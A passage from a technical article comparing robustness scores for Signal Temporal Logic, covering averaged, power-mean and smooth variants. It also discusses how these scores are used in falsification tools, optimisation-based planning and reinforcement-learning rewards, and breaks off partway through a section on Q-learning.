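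"Averaged always" similarly averages the worst margin so far. On the varying drive, the worst margin so far is 4, 2, 1 and 1, which averages 2, while the steady drive still gets 1. A positive value only shows that the condition held at the start of the window. Akazaki and Hasuo therefore keep the ordinary "always" for the required window and add the averaged operator after it. This can express, for example, a rule that a gearbox shifting into first gear must stay there for 50 ms, and preferably longer.

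They tested the idea on falsification, the search for an input that makes a system break its requirement, using a simulated automatic transmission. One task was to find throttle and brake inputs that put the car in fourth gear within 4 seconds. With the ordinary formula, "never in fourth gear during the first 4 seconds", the search succeeded in 0 of 20 attempts. When they added "and preferably not before 10 seconds", it succeeded in 17. The gear signal is always 1 or −1, so under the ordinary formula a run that reaches fourth gear at 5 seconds scores the same as one that reaches it at 9. Under the extended formula these runs score about 0.17 and 0.83, so the search can favor the closer one. On another task, keeping the engine below 2,000 rpm for 40 seconds, successes rose from 32 to 81 out of 100. When the engine only had to stay below 2,000 rpm for 20 seconds, the search succeeded every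 time with both formulas.

### The plain average

Lindemann and Dimarogonas average the margins themselves. Their discrete average space robustness, written $A$ here, replaces the minimum in "always" and "until":

$$
\begin{aligned}
A(\Box_{[a,b]}\varphi,t) &= \frac1N\sum_{t'\in[t+a,\,t+b]}A(\varphi,t')\\
A(\varphi_1\,\mathcal U_{[a,b]}\,\varphi_2,t) &= \max_{t'\in[t+a,\,t+b]}\frac12\Big(\operatorname*{mean}_{t''\in[t,t']}A(\varphi_1,t'')+A(\varphi_2,t')\Big)
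\end{aligned}
$$

$N$ is the number of samples in the window. "And" remains a minimum and "eventually" a maximum. The varying drive now scores 2.5 and the steady one 1. The main motive was faster computation. Because a sum is linear, a controller whose task contains no "or" can plan by solving a convex quadratic program, which is much easier than the mixed-integer programs that the minimum usually requires.

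Averaging makes the score unsound, because a positive score no longer guarantees that the car followed the rule. A drive with gap margins of 6, 4, −1 and 7 averages 4, better than either drive above, although the car broke the rule at the third instant. Lindemann and Dimarogonas therefore make the controller satisfy each predicate at every required instant as a separate constraint, so the average only ranks plans that already comply.

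Even so, it can rank them in an uncomfortable way. In their example a pump fills a water tank that leaks into another one. The level must be at least 1 during two periods, from 144 to 216 seconds and from 372 to 444, and the total amount of pumping is limited. They planned the pumping once to maximise the standard score and once to maximise the average:

| | Sum of all margins | Worst margin |
|---|---|---|
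| Plan that maximises the standard score | 3.01 | 0.215 |
| Plan that maximises the average | 5.12 | 0 |

With a sample every 12 seconds, the two periods contain 14 samples, and 14 times 0.215 is 3.01, so the standard-score plan must hold the water almost exactly 0.215 above the limit at every sample. The averaging plan stores more water overall and tolerates larger disturbances between 150 and 200 seconds, but at 216 seconds the level barely reaches the limit, so any drop breaks the rule. Lindemann and Dimarogonas conclude that the standard score may suit safety-critical systems better, and that averages are a good alternative where constraints are mostly soft.

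### Adding up the good moments

For "eventually", the natural wish is to reach the goal soon and stay there. Haghighi, Mehdipour and colleagues (2019), in *Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications with Smooth Cumulative Quantitative Semantics*, build this into the score by adding up the positive margins:

$$\rho^+(\Diamond_{[a,b]}\varphi,t)=\sum_{t'\in[t+a,\,t+b]}\rho^+(\varphi,t')$$

As with Akazaki and Hasuo, the negative margins go into a separate score. One example requires a signal to enter the band between 1 and 3 at some point within 10 time steps. Two signals reach the middle of the band, so both have a standard score of 1. One has a cumulative score of 2.5, and the other has 7.5 because it arrives earlier and stays longer.

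No value is more than 1 away from the edge of that band, so 7.5 cannot be a distance. It is closer to a count of good samples, each weighted by its margin. Recording the same signal twice as often also roughly doubles the sum. Ten samples with a margin of 0.2 add up to 2, while a single sample in the middle of the band gives only 1, even though a constant sensor error of 0.3 could put all ten outside the band and would leave the single one inside.

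Haghighi and colleagues use a smooth approximation of this score to plan paths by gradient ascent, which repeatedly changes a plan by a small step in the direction that raises the score fastest. They report that the resulting controllers reach the desired states sooner and spend more time there. Both behaviours raise the sum, so the result is better evidence that the optimisation works than that the paths are safer.

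### Two branches

None of these scores averages over "and", where the smallest margin hides the others just as strongly. A robot with a barely sufficient battery gets the same score whether it is well clear of an obstacle or only slightly clear. In *Arithmetic-Geometric Mean Robustness for Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta (2019) average over every operator except "not" and keep soundness by using different formulas for success and failure.

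They first rescale every signal to the range from −1 to 1, which also puts different units on a common scale. For an "and" of $m$ terms with normalised margins $\eta_1,\dots,\eta_m$, the score is:

$$
\eta_{\wedge}=
\begin{cases}
\sqrt[m]{\prod_i(1+\eta_i)}-1 & \text{if every } \eta_i>0\\[4pt]
\frac1m\sum_i \min(0,\eta_i) & \text{otherwise}
\end{cases}
$$

The upper branch adds 1 to each margin, takes the geometric mean and subtracts 1. If all margins are positive, every factor exceeds 1 and so does their mean, which makes the score positive. The lower branch applies if any margin is zero or negative. It sets the positive margins to 0 before averaging, so they cannot offset a violation.

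| Normalised margins | Standard score | Plain average | Arithmetic-geometric score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.28 |
| 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| −0.1 and 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.2 | −0.05 |

"Always" applies the same formula to the samples in its window. "Or" and "eventually" use the mirror image of that formula. If at least one term is positive, the score is the average of the positive parts. Otherwise, it is $1-\sqrt[m]{\prod_i(1-\eta_i)}$.

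In their continuous-time paper, which replaces the sums and products with integrals, Mehdipour and colleagues explain why they use two kinds of mean. "Eventually" needs only one good moment, so they use the arithmetic mean, which a single large value can raise a lot. "Always" needs every moment to be good, so they use the geometric mean, which is lower when the values are uneven. They expect a single near-violation to lower the "always" score significantly.

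This formula penalizes a margin near zero only mildly, because the added 1 makes its factor close to 1. Take 100 samples, of which 99 have a margin of 0.5 and one has a margin of 0.001. The score is 0.494, barely lower than if all 100 were at 0.5. If the weak sample's margin then falls to −0.001, the score drops to −0.00001, losing nearly all its value after almost no earlier decline. Mehdipour and colleagues note that their score is not smooth where a sub-formula changes from true to false.

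They also state that no perturbation smaller than a positive score can change the verdict. This is right for "eventually", since the average of the positive parts never exceeds the best margin. It is wrong for "always" and "and", because the geometric mean is never below the worst margin and usually exceeds it. Margins of 0.1 and 0.5 score 0.28, but lowering both by 0.15 breaks the requirement. So averaging makes the score more cautious for goals the system must eventually reach, and less cautious for limits it must never cross.

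### What the control experiments found

Mehdipour and colleagues compared the scores on simulated robots in a plane. In one task the robot stays in its starting region for 5 steps, visits one region between steps 6 and 10 and another between steps 11 and 15, and avoids an obstacle throughout. A mixed-integer solver that maximised the standard score found two different paths with the same best score of 1. Both paths reached their best margin in each region at a single step. The target regions are 2 units wide, so no visit can have a margin above 1, and once a path passes through the middle of each region, longer visits do not raise the score. Gradient ascent on the arithmetic-geometric score produced a path that stayed inside the first region for two steps and passed closer to the centres of the regions. The comparison is not quite even, because the solver needed a linearised model of the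 robot and gradient ascent used the original one.

In the most informative experiment, Mehdipour and colleagues compared two plans for a robot that had to visit one square between steps 1 and 5 and another between steps 6 and 10. One plan maximised a smooth approximation of the standard score and passed through the centre of each square for one step. The other maximised the arithmetic-geometric score and stayed in the squares for two and three steps. They then added random errors to the control inputs and ran 100 simulations with various noise levels. The smooth-approximation plan failed 58% of the time and the arithmetic-geometric plan 41%.

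The improvement is real, but it arises because this task consists entirely of "eventually" requirements. A robot that stays in a square for three steps has three chances to be inside it when the noise pushes it around, and there is no limit it must always respect. The water tank task consists entirely of "always" requirements, and there the averaging plan had no margin left at its weakest instant. Neither experiment compares the standard score with an average on a noisy task that has both kinds of requirement, although most safety problems are of that kind.

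### Choosing how much the worst margin weighs

Between the minimum and the average lies a continuous range. Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta (2025), in *Generalized Mean Robustness for Signal Temporal Logic*, define a family of scores using power means, with parameters that control how conservative the score is. They show that the family covers many of the earlier scores. The power mean of $N$ positive margins with exponent $p$ is:

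$$M_p(a_1,\dots,a_N)=\Big(\frac1N\sum_i a_i^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p}$$

An exponent of 1 gives the ordinary average, and as $p$ approaches 0 the result approaches the geometric mean. Large negative exponents let the smallest margin dominate, and in the limit the result is the minimum. For the two drives:

| Exponent | Margins 4, 2, 1, 3 | Margins 1, 1, 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (average) | 2.5 | 1 |
| near 0 (geometric mean) | 2.21 | 1 |
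| −1 | 1.92 | 1 |
| −10 | 1.15 | 1 |
| $-\infty$ (minimum) | 1 | 1 |

With a negative exponent, every margin still affects the score, but large margins do little to offset a near-violation. The 100 samples with one margin of 0.001, which scored 0.494 above, score about 0.08 with an exponent of −1 and 0.0016 with −10.

Negative exponents also allow a partial return to the distance reading. The sum in the formula is at least as large as the term from the smallest margin alone, and it follows that

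$$M_p \le N^{1/|p|}\,\min_i a_i \qquad (p<0).$$

With $N = 4$ samples and an exponent of $p = -10$, the score can exceed the worst margin by at most 15%. An engineer who divides the score by $N^{1/|p|}$ can therefore safely read the result as a distance, provided that the predicate functions are signed distances. With $p = -1$ and 100 samples, the divisor is 100 and the guarantee is nearly useless.

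The requirement doesn't determine the exponent, so someone still has to choose it. Economists face the same choice when they use power means to set how much priority the worst-off get. The noise example at the start of this section suggests a principled answer: weigh each margin by how likely a disturbance is to exceed it. By that standard, an increase from 1 m to 2 m removed all the risk at that instant and an increase from 3 m to 4 m removed none, although a plain average values both increases equally.

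### Writing duration into the formula

If an engineer cares how long a condition holds, the requirement can state the duration and the score can remain a margin. *Cumulative-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds an operator $C_I^\tau\varphi$, which requires $\varphi$ to hold for at least $\tau$ time steps in total, not necessarily consecutive, within the window $I$.

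The score of $C_I^\tau\varphi$ is the $\tau$-th largest margin in the window. With $\tau=1$ this is the maximum, as in "eventually", and when $\tau$ is the number of samples it is the minimum, as in "always". In one of the paper's examples, a signal must exceed 1 at four or more of seven samples, and its margins are 1, 2, 3, 6, 9, −1 and 4. The fourth largest is 3. (The paper gives 4, apparently by mistake, because lowering the signal by 3.5 at every sample would leave only three samples above 1.) Chen and colleagues prove that the verdict stays the same as long as every margin changes by less than the score. The earlier argument for the minimum and maximum applies here too, because the $\tau$-th largest of several numbers never changes by more than the largest change in any of them.

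One real rule of this form is in the IEEE 1547-2018 standard, which limits how much overvoltage a generator, such as a solar installation, may cause on the power grid. The voltage must never exceed 2 times its nominal peak, and within any one-minute window it may exceed 1.7 times the peak for at most 1.6 ms in total. With a sample every 0.1 ms, the score for the second part is the margin of the 17th-worst sample, so the 16 worst don't affect it. On 100 simulated one-minute traces, a monitor that checked all the voltage limits as the data came in could stop early on 92 of them and saved about 45% of the simulation time.

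Another case is a formula that Chen and colleagues use for an artificial pancreas, which limits the time blood glucose spends above 180 mg/dL to less than a quarter of the day, or 360 minutes. In one simulated day, glucose exceeded 180 mg/dL three times, for 170, 130 and 80 minutes. The total of 380 minutes breaks the rule, although no single episode does.

This operator still allows masking, since only one margin determines its score. It changes which margin that is, and the formula shows why that margin was chosen. An average weighs brief large violations against long small ones implicitly, whereas this operator requires an engineer, a doctor or a regulator to specify a threshold and a duration.

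### When one instant is enough

The argument for the minimum is that some failures happen in an instant and later good behaviour cannot undo them. If the limit in the car's rule were the bumper of the car ahead, the drive with margins 6, 4, −1 and 7 would include a collision, and its average of 4 would be an absurd score. The two-branch score avoids that mistake, but it can still be higher for the more dangerous of two drives that both comply. Normalised margins of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.01 score 0.62, while a steady 0.2 scores 0.2. A controller that maximises this score would choose the first drive, which almost ended in a crash.

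Most written limits, however, are buffers set short of the point of impact. If the limit is 10 m, a car that spends a second at 9.5 m has lost some protection without hitting anything. The total time spent inside the buffer is a reasonable measure of exposure. The minimum is too blunt, because it gives a momentary dip and an hour of tailgating to the same distance the same score. The overvoltage rule has both kinds of limit, with a ceiling that the voltage may never exceed and an allowance of time above a lower threshold. A rule for the car could do the same by applying "always" to a gap of at least 2 m and limiting the total time spent below 10 m.

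## The view that the score is a guide for search

Engineers who search for faults or plan movements by computer use a program that tries many drives and compares how close they come to breaking or meeting the rule. On this view, the score needs the right sign, to show whether a drive meets the rule, and a useful slope, to show whether a small change to the drive brings it closer to the search's goal. The size of the score need not mean anything.

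Cubing every score turns 2 into 8 and −0.5 into −0.125. The new numbers are no longer distances to violation, but the signs and the ranking of drives stay the same, so a program that only compares scores takes the same steps as before. A program that follows slopes does worse because the cube is almost flat near zero. At a score of 0.1, the cube's slope is 0.03 instead of 1, so progress slows just where the verdict is about to change.

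Even the sign of the score matters less here than it did for the distance reading, because once a search has produced a trace, the program can check directly whether the trace satisfies the formula. As long as someone runs that check, an error in the score wastes time or leads the search to the wrong place, but it doesn't make a bad trace pass.

### Searching for a violation

*Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) illustrates falsification with a simulated car that starts at rest and must not exceed a speed of 120 in the first 20 seconds. Each input is described by ten numbers, which give the throttle at seven moments spread evenly over 50 seconds and the brake at three. A curve fills in the values between those moments.

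The search program picks ten numbers, the simulator runs the car, and a monitor computes the score, which is 120 minus the highest speed in the first 20 seconds. Full throttle at the first three moments and none afterwards gives a top speed of 119.6 and a score of 0.42. The third moment comes at 16.7 seconds, so the driver is already easing off at 20 seconds. The program records this input and its score, then selects another input with a lower predicted score. Full throttle at all seven moments raises the top speed to 120.2 and lowers the score to −0.21. The search stops there because the engineer now has a run that breaks the rule.

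Under a speed limit of 120, a car that never moves gets a score of 120, while a car that almost breaks the limit gets a score near 0. Both obey the limit, but the second car's run is the better place to continue searching for a violation.

Simulators of this kind usually supply no derivatives, so most search programs treat them as black boxes and work from the scores alone. Simulated annealing, for example, changes the input at random, keeps improvements, and occasionally accepts a worse input to escape a local optimum. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the scores and tries the input that looks most promising. If such a search finds no fault, the system may still be faulty, because the search has tried only a limited number of inputs of restricted form.

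### What the falsification competition found

The yearly ARCH-COMP competition compares these tools on shared models. Under the rules in *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026), each tool tries ten times to find a violation of each requirement, with at most 1,500 simulations per attempt. One model is the car above, and the table shows the results for its speed limit and for a second requirement, that engine speed must stay below 4,750 rpm for 10 seconds. The table leaves out tools that ran only under the competition's fixed input format.

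| Tool | How it searches | Speed limit: successes, mean simulations | Engine limit: successes, mean simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Tries inputs at random | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10, 7.6 |
| ARIsTEO | Searches a cheap approximate model, then checks the real one | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10, 17.2 |
| ATheNA | Lowers a blend of the score and a hand-written goal | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10, 179.2 |
| Ψ-TaLiRo | Bayesian optimisation | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10, 9.7 |
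| ForeSee | Scores some parts of the formula and uses plain verdicts for others | 8 of 10, 472.6 | 7 of 10, 52.4 |
| FalCAuN | Learns a finite model of the car and checks the formula on it | 10 of 10, 448 | 10 of 10, 128 |

On the engine limit, random guessing needed fewer simulations than any of the tools. Many inputs break that limit, so a score can add little. The speed limit is much harder to break, because even full throttle exceeds it by only 0.2, and the inputs that break it lie in one small region of the input space. The score should help here, since more throttle raises the top speed and lowers the score, yet three of the tools that use it failed in every attempt. ATheNA failed even though its hand-written goal already favored high throttle and low brake. Ψ-TaLiRo's failure is weaker evidence, because it had to share its 1,500 simulations among all ten requirements on this model.

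FalCAuN, the only tool to succeed every time, does not minimise a score. It allows only three throttle values, 0, 50 and 100, so full throttle was one of the few settings it could try.

The score can also lack a useful slope. For the rule that a car shifting into first gear must stay there for 2.5 seconds, the engineers who set up ATheNA gave the score a weight of 0 and relied entirely on a goal they had written after studying the model. The search succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts, against 1 of 10 for random inputs. As in Akazaki and Hasuo's fourth-gear task, a gear's margin doesn't shrink gradually as a violation approaches.

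The tool FReaK, which did not enter in 2026, found a way to break the speed limit in all ten of its attempts in 2025, using an average of 4.8 simulations. It learns an approximate linear model of the car from the runs so far, finds the trajectory with the lowest score in that model, and tries the corresponding input on the real simulator. The score is a good guide there, partly because the search can minimise it exactly on the simpler model instead of by trial and error.

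Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues use a language model to propose inputs, and in all ten attempts their tool breaks the speed limit in the first simulation, before any score exists. The prompt names the inputs "throttle" and "brake" and states the speed rule, so the language model proposes pressing the accelerator. On 14 of 21 requirements the tool matched or beat the best entry from the 2025 competition, although it was limited to 100 simulations per attempt. It never broke the first-gear rule. On a neural network that controls a levitating magnet, it succeeded once in ten attempts, while random inputs succeeded every time with an average of 38.6 simulations. Knowing what the words mean helps much more with a car than with a system whose behaviour is hard to guess from the names.

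When the first input fails, the prompt for the next one includes the moment that determined the score, which for the near miss is the speed of 119.6 at 20 seconds. Using the minimum, which critics say masks everything else, helps here because the score comes from a single instant and the search can target that instant. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues found that adding this information tended to improve the search, and they note that an averaged score would need a different notion of critical time.

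### Planning exactly, and the price

A planner searches for the control inputs that maximize the score. It can find the best possible plan when the predicate functions are linear and the system is also linear, meaning that its next state is a weighted sum of its current state and inputs. The only obstacle is then that the score's minimum and maximum operations are not linear.

Raman and colleagues remove it with binary variables, which may only be 0 or 1. To make $r$ equal the smallest of the margins $a_1,\dots,a_M$, they give each margin a binary variable $p_i$, choose a very large constant $B$, and require:

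$$
\sum_i p_i=1,\qquad r\le a_i,\qquad a_i-(1-p_i)B\;\le\; r\;\le\; a_i+(1-p_i)B \qquad\text{for every } i
$$

Exactly one $p_i$ is 1, and for that $i$ the last condition forces $r$ to equal the margin $a_i$. For the others, $B$ makes the condition so loose that it has no effect. Suppose the margins are $a_1=1$ and $a_2=3$. Setting $p_2=1$ would force $r=3$, but $r$ must also be at most 1, so the solver has to set $p_1=1$, which gives $r=1$. For a maximum, the middle condition becomes $r\ge a_i$.

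The result is a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables are continuous and others are whole numbers. Solvers can prove that no better plan exists, but these problems are NP-hard, and in practice the worst cases take time exponential in the number of binary variables. That number grows with the length of the plan times the number of operators in the formula. Ten operators over 30 time steps give about 300 binary variables and $2^{300}\approx10^{90}$ combinations. A good solver usually rules out almost all of them without checking each one, but this isn't guaranteed.

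Raman and colleagues compared this encoding with one that enforces only the yes-or-no verdict. They used four formulas over 30 time steps and let the solver choose the signals directly rather than through a system's inputs. For three formulas, the solver finished within 0.14 seconds under both encodings. The fourth required that, at some moment in the first 0.2 seconds, one signal exceed 0.1 and two others each exceed 0.1 within the following 0.1 seconds. The solver took 0.2 seconds on this formula with the yes-or-no encoding and 238.6 seconds with the score encoding. Raman and colleagues could not explain the difference without further study.

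Formulas built only from linear predicates, "and" and "always" avoid the problem. Every condition must hold, so the solver has no choices to make. Raman and colleagues prove that their encoding then leaves a linear program, which computers solve quickly, provided that the planning problem without the formula was already easy. "Or" and "eventually" slow the solver down because it must choose which branch to satisfy or when to satisfy the condition.

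The slower encoding, which computes the score, is useful when no plan satisfies the formula. The engineer can then ask for a score above, say, −0.2 and get a plan that breaks the rule slightly, whereas a yes-or-no encoding has no threshold to lower.

### A smooth minimum

Planners for long tasks or nonlinear systems usually give up the guarantee of a best plan and use gradient ascent. Masking makes the standard score awkward for this, because the score's slope is zero with respect to every margin except the smallest. When several margins tie for smallest, the score has no single slope. In the steady drive, where the margin is 1 m at all four instants, increasing only one gap leaves the score at 1.

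Pant, Abbas and Mangharam (2017), in *Smooth Operator*, replaced the minimum with a smooth function, as Gilpin, Kurtz and Lin (2020), in *A Smooth Robustness Measure of Signal Temporal Logic for Symbolic Control*, recount. The function is the log-sum-exponential:

$$
\widetilde{\min}(a_1,\dots,a_M)=-\frac1k\ln\sum_{i=1}^M e^{-k a_i}
$$

The number $k>0$ sets the sharpness. The exponential turns the smallest margin into the largest term of the sum, so that term dominates, and the logarithm converts the sum back into a margin.

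The size of the error follows from two bounds on the sum. Let $m$ be the true minimum. The sum contains the term $e^{-km}$, so it is at least that large. It has $M$ terms, none larger than $e^{-km}$, so it is at most $M e^{-km}$. Taking logarithms and multiplying by $-1/k$ reverses the inequalities:

$$
m-\frac{\ln M}{k}\;\le\;\widetilde{\min}(a_1,\dots,a_M)\;\le\; m
$$

The error is largest when all margins are equal. The gap margins of the two earlier drives give:

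| Sharpness $k$ | Margins 4, 2, 1, 3 | Margins 1, 1, 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 | −0.39 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| True minimum | 1 | 1 |

At low sharpness, the smooth minimum scores the varying drive higher, as the averaged scores did. It also gives the steady drive a negative score, although that drive never breaks the rule. Just two margins of 0.5 produce this error at $k=1$, since $0.5-\ln 2\approx-0.19$.

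In exchange, the score now has a nonzero slope in every margin. The slope for $a_i$ is $e^{-ka_i}/\sum_j e^{-ka_j}$, and the slopes add up to 1. On the varying drive with $k=1$ they are 0.03, 0.24, 0.64 and 0.09, so a planner mostly widens the smallest gap but also improves the others. With $k=10$, the slope for the smallest gap is more than 0.9999, so the planner behaves almost as it would with the ordinary minimum. The designer has to trade an accurate score against informative slopes. The right $k$ also depends on the unit, because a sharpness of 1 per metre is 0.01 per centimetre.

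Longer windows require sharper functions, with a larger $k$. For "always" over 100 samples, the error can reach $4.6/k$, so $k$ must be at least about 46 to keep it below 0.1.

### When a broken rule looks satisfied

The matching smooth maximum, $\frac1k\ln\sum_i e^{ka_i}$, instead overestimates the true maximum by up to $\ln(M)/k$. Suppose a robot must be inside a charging bay at one of two moments and misses by 0.5 m both times. The true score is −0.5, but at $k=1$ the smooth score is about +0.19, so a planner that uses only the sign to judge success would report success.

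A tolerance can fix this. Errors from nested operators at most add up, so for "always, over 100 samples, eventually, within 10 samples", the smooth score is at most $\ln(100)/k$ below the standard score and at most $\ln(10)/k$ above it. With $k=10$, any plan with a smooth score above $\ln(10)/10 \approx 0.23$ therefore satisfies the formula.

Gilpin and colleagues instead change the maximum so that it can never be too high. They keep the smooth minimum, which already errs low, and use a weighted average for the maximum:

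$$
\widetilde{\max}(a_1,\dots,a_M)=\frac{\sum_i a_i\,e^{k a_i}}{\sum_i e^{k a_i}}
$$

An average never exceeds its largest member, so using one in place of the maximum never raises the score. The two misses of −0.5 now score −0.5, and two successes of 0.5 score 0.5. Since neither replacement overestimates, the whole score doesn't either, and a positive value implies that the formula holds. Negation would turn an underestimate into an overestimate, so Gilpin and colleagues first rewrite the formula so that "not" applies only to single predicates, which is always possible.

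Their error bound for the maximum depends on the gap between the two largest margins, and it does not shrink with $k$ when those margins are equal. The approximation still converges as $k$ grows. The weighted average equals the log-sum-exponential maximum minus $1/k$ times the entropy of the weights, a measure of how evenly they are spread. The entropy of $M$ weights is at most $\ln M$, so the average is never more than $\ln(M)/k$ below the true maximum, even when the largest margins are equal.

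The derivative that Gilpin and colleagues give implies that raising a margin lowers the score if that margin lies more than $1/k$ below the smooth maximum. With $k=1$, margins of 3 and 0 score 2.86, while 3 and 1 score 2.76, although the second robot is at least as well off at both moments. A planner that follows the slope would therefore move the robot further from the goal at the worse moment. This can do no harm to a robot that needs to reach the goal only once, but a useful slope should never lower a plan's score for improving one margin.

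### How the smooth scores compare

Gilpin and colleagues planned paths for a simulated robot that had to avoid an obstacle, visit a target and reach a goal. With both sharpness parameters at 2, the robot arrived early and stayed in each region as long as possible. In a second task, the robot had to pass through a narrow tunnel within 20 steps, and it found a way through with the parameters at 10. The smooth minimum over the 21 samples of that task can be too low by up to 1.5 when $k=2$ but only by up to 0.3 when $k=10$, so a low $k$ can make a passable tunnel look blocked. They found no satisfying path with the arithmetic-geometric score of Mehdipour and colleagues.

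They then compared three scores over many runs with random starting positions and random first guesses, setting the parameters of their own score to 1. Each run maximised one of the scores, and they graded the resulting path by the standard score:

| Score maximised | Mean standard score | Standard deviation | Mean time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gilpin and colleagues | 0.174 | 0.128 | 11.9 |
| Log-sum-exponential for both minimum and maximum | −0.120 | 0.336 | 11.9 |
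| Arithmetic-geometric | −5.467 | 1.240 | 0.5 |

The average path from the log-sum-exponential score broke the rule, which is consistent with a score that can overestimate the maximum. The last row, for the arithmetic-geometric score, is harder to interpret. Gilpin and colleagues attribute the result to the score's many local optima and its kinks, where gradient methods work poorly. But they optimised this score with different software, and its runs took half a second, compared with twelve seconds for the others, so some of the gap may come from the optimiser stopping early.

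All three methods find only local optima, so a planner can settle on a path that no small change improves and miss a much better one. The advantage of Gilpin and colleagues' method is speed on long tasks. When they lengthened a task in which the robot stops at charging stations, or added stations, the time to find a path grew roughly in proportion. The worst-case time for mixed-integer planning grows exponentially, but they did not run a mixed-integer solver on the same tasks.

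### Differentiating through a formula

A smooth score allows an STL formula to be used in training a neural network, which learns by following slopes. Backpropagation computes these slopes by recording every arithmetic step of a calculation, then going through the record in reverse and using the chain rule to work out how much each input affected the result. For the car with its two limits and a smooth minimum with $k=1$, the reverse pass gives a slope of 0.57 for the gap at $t=2$ and −0.08 for the speed at that instant. The slope for speed is negative because the predicate function is $30-\text{speed}$. If a neural network chose the pedal positions, the pass would continue through the model of the car to the network's weights.

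Leung, Aréchiga and Pavone built formulas into the machine-learning library PyTorch in this way. Their first version (2019) fitted the numbers inside a formula, such as its thresholds, to recorded signals. A later tool, STLCG, helps a program learn to produce signals that satisfy a given formula. Chevallier, Smola and colleagues (2025) write in *GradSTL* that both STLCG and its successor, STLCG++, assume that samples arrive at equal intervals, which isn't always true of real sensors.

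GradSTL drops that assumption by subtracting the time since the previous sample from both ends of the time window at each step. With samples at 0, 2.3, 3.9 and 7.7 seconds, the window for "eventually, between 5 and 10 seconds from now" goes from $[5,10]$ to $[2.7,7.7]$, then $[1.1,6.1]$, then $[-2.7,2.3]$. The last window contains 0, so the sample at 7.7 seconds counts.

Chevallier and colleagues wrote these definitions in Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs, and generated the working code from them automatically. Their smoothing is the log-sum-exponential with $\gamma=1/k$. They proved that the derivative is correct for every $\gamma$ above 0 and that the score is sound in the limit as $\gamma$ goes to 0.

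The guarantees of a correct sign and a correct derivative never apply to the same calculation. Training needs a positive $\gamma$, where the derivative is right but the sign can be wrong. For example, at $\gamma=1$ the verified maximum of −0.5 and −0.5 is +0.19. The Isabelle proof shows that the code computes the smooth score and its derivative correctly, but the score can still have the wrong sign, which is the flaw that Gilpin and colleagues set out to remove.

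The handling of time also distorts the slope. The yes-or-no version checks whether a sample has entered the window, while the numerical version puts the time offset into the same minimum or maximum as the margins. For "always" starting now, the printed definition takes the larger of a sample's margin and the negative of the seconds elapsed. A car that is 5 m too close after 0.1 seconds therefore contributes $\max(-5,-0.1)=-0.1$. The sign is correct, but the size is set by the elapsed time instead of the gap. The slope for that gap is also close to zero, below 0.01 even at $\gamma=1$, so training does little to correct a large violation that happens early.

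Their demonstration uses a medical robot that must fetch medicine from a cabinet, spend 5 seconds there and 5 seconds at the patient's bedside, return to its dock within 50 seconds, keep to a speed limit and avoid the furniture. The starting path runs in straight lines through the obstacles and has fifty samples, which are more frequent where it crosses furniture. After 500 rounds of adjustment, the plotted path bends around the furniture and visits each place. The optimiser moved the sampled positions directly, without a neural network or a model of the robot's motors, so the experiment tests whether the slopes are good enough to repair a path, but not how well they train a controller.

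## The view that the score is a reward

Training a controller with gradients computed through a formula requires a differentiable model of the system, and many machines have no such model. Reinforcement learning does not need one. A program tries actions on a real or simulated system and gradually improves its policy, the rule that picks an action from the current state. After every action it receives a number, the reward, and it adjusts the policy to maximize the total reward on average. The standard algorithms assume that each reward depends only on the current state and action, because the policy's only input is the current state.

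Rewards are hard to write by hand, but a formula already specifies what the system should do, and a monitor can turn it into a number without further design. The score also helps early in training, when almost every run fails. If all failures earned 0, the rewards would not distinguish the ones that came closest. With the score, a drive whose gap dips to 9.5 m gets −0.5 and one whose gap dips to 4 m gets −6, so training can favor the first long before any drive complies.

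### One number for a whole run

A program may take hundreds of actions in a run but receives only one score, after the run ends. The score therefore distinguishes failed runs from each other but does not show which action caused a failure.

It also depends on the past. If a robot must visit region A and then region B, the right move from a given position depends on whether it has already visited A, which can't be determined from its position alone.

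The minimum adds a difficulty of its own. Suppose a car must keep a gap of at least 10 m at five instants, and compare four drives by their gap margins:

| Drive | $t=0$ | $t=1$ | $t=2$ | $t=3$ | $t=4$ | Standard score | Sum of margins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near miss, then stays close | 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 7.5 |
| Near miss, then backs off | 4 | 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.5 | 19.5 |
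| Violation, then keeps violating | 4 | −0.5 | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.5 | 2.3 |
| Violation, then backs off | 4 | −0.5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | −0.5 | 18.5 |

After the near miss, the car cannot raise its score above 0.5, so it gets no reward for backing off. After the violation, it can keep breaking the rule without lowering its score, as long as it never breaks it by more than 0.5 m. This is masking again, except that the margin that masks the others is now in the past, so no action can change it.

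More memory does not solve this. For a single "always", the state needs only one extra number, the worst margin so far. The program can then reward each step with the change in that number, and the starting value plus these changes equals the final score. On the first drive, the worst margin starts at 4, and the rewards are −3.5 at $t=1$ and 0 from then on. Each reward now depends only on the enlarged state, as the algorithms require, but every action after the near miss still earns 0.

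Rewarding the margin at each instant does distinguish the drives, as the last column shows. But the sum of the margins is the plain average times the number of instants, so it has the same flaw as the average. The fourth drive gets 18.5 despite breaking the rule, more than the 7.5 for the first drive, which complied. Since reinforcement learning adds up rewards, any scheme that simply rewards the margin at each step has this flaw.

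### A window on the past

Aksaray, Jones and colleagues (2016), in *Q-Learning for Robust Satisfaction of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, set out the approach that later methods often use as a baseline. Q-learning keeps a table with an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the total future reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$. After each action, which leads to a reward $r$ and a new state $s'$, it moves the estimate towards what it has just observed:

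$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a)+\alpha\big[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\big]$$

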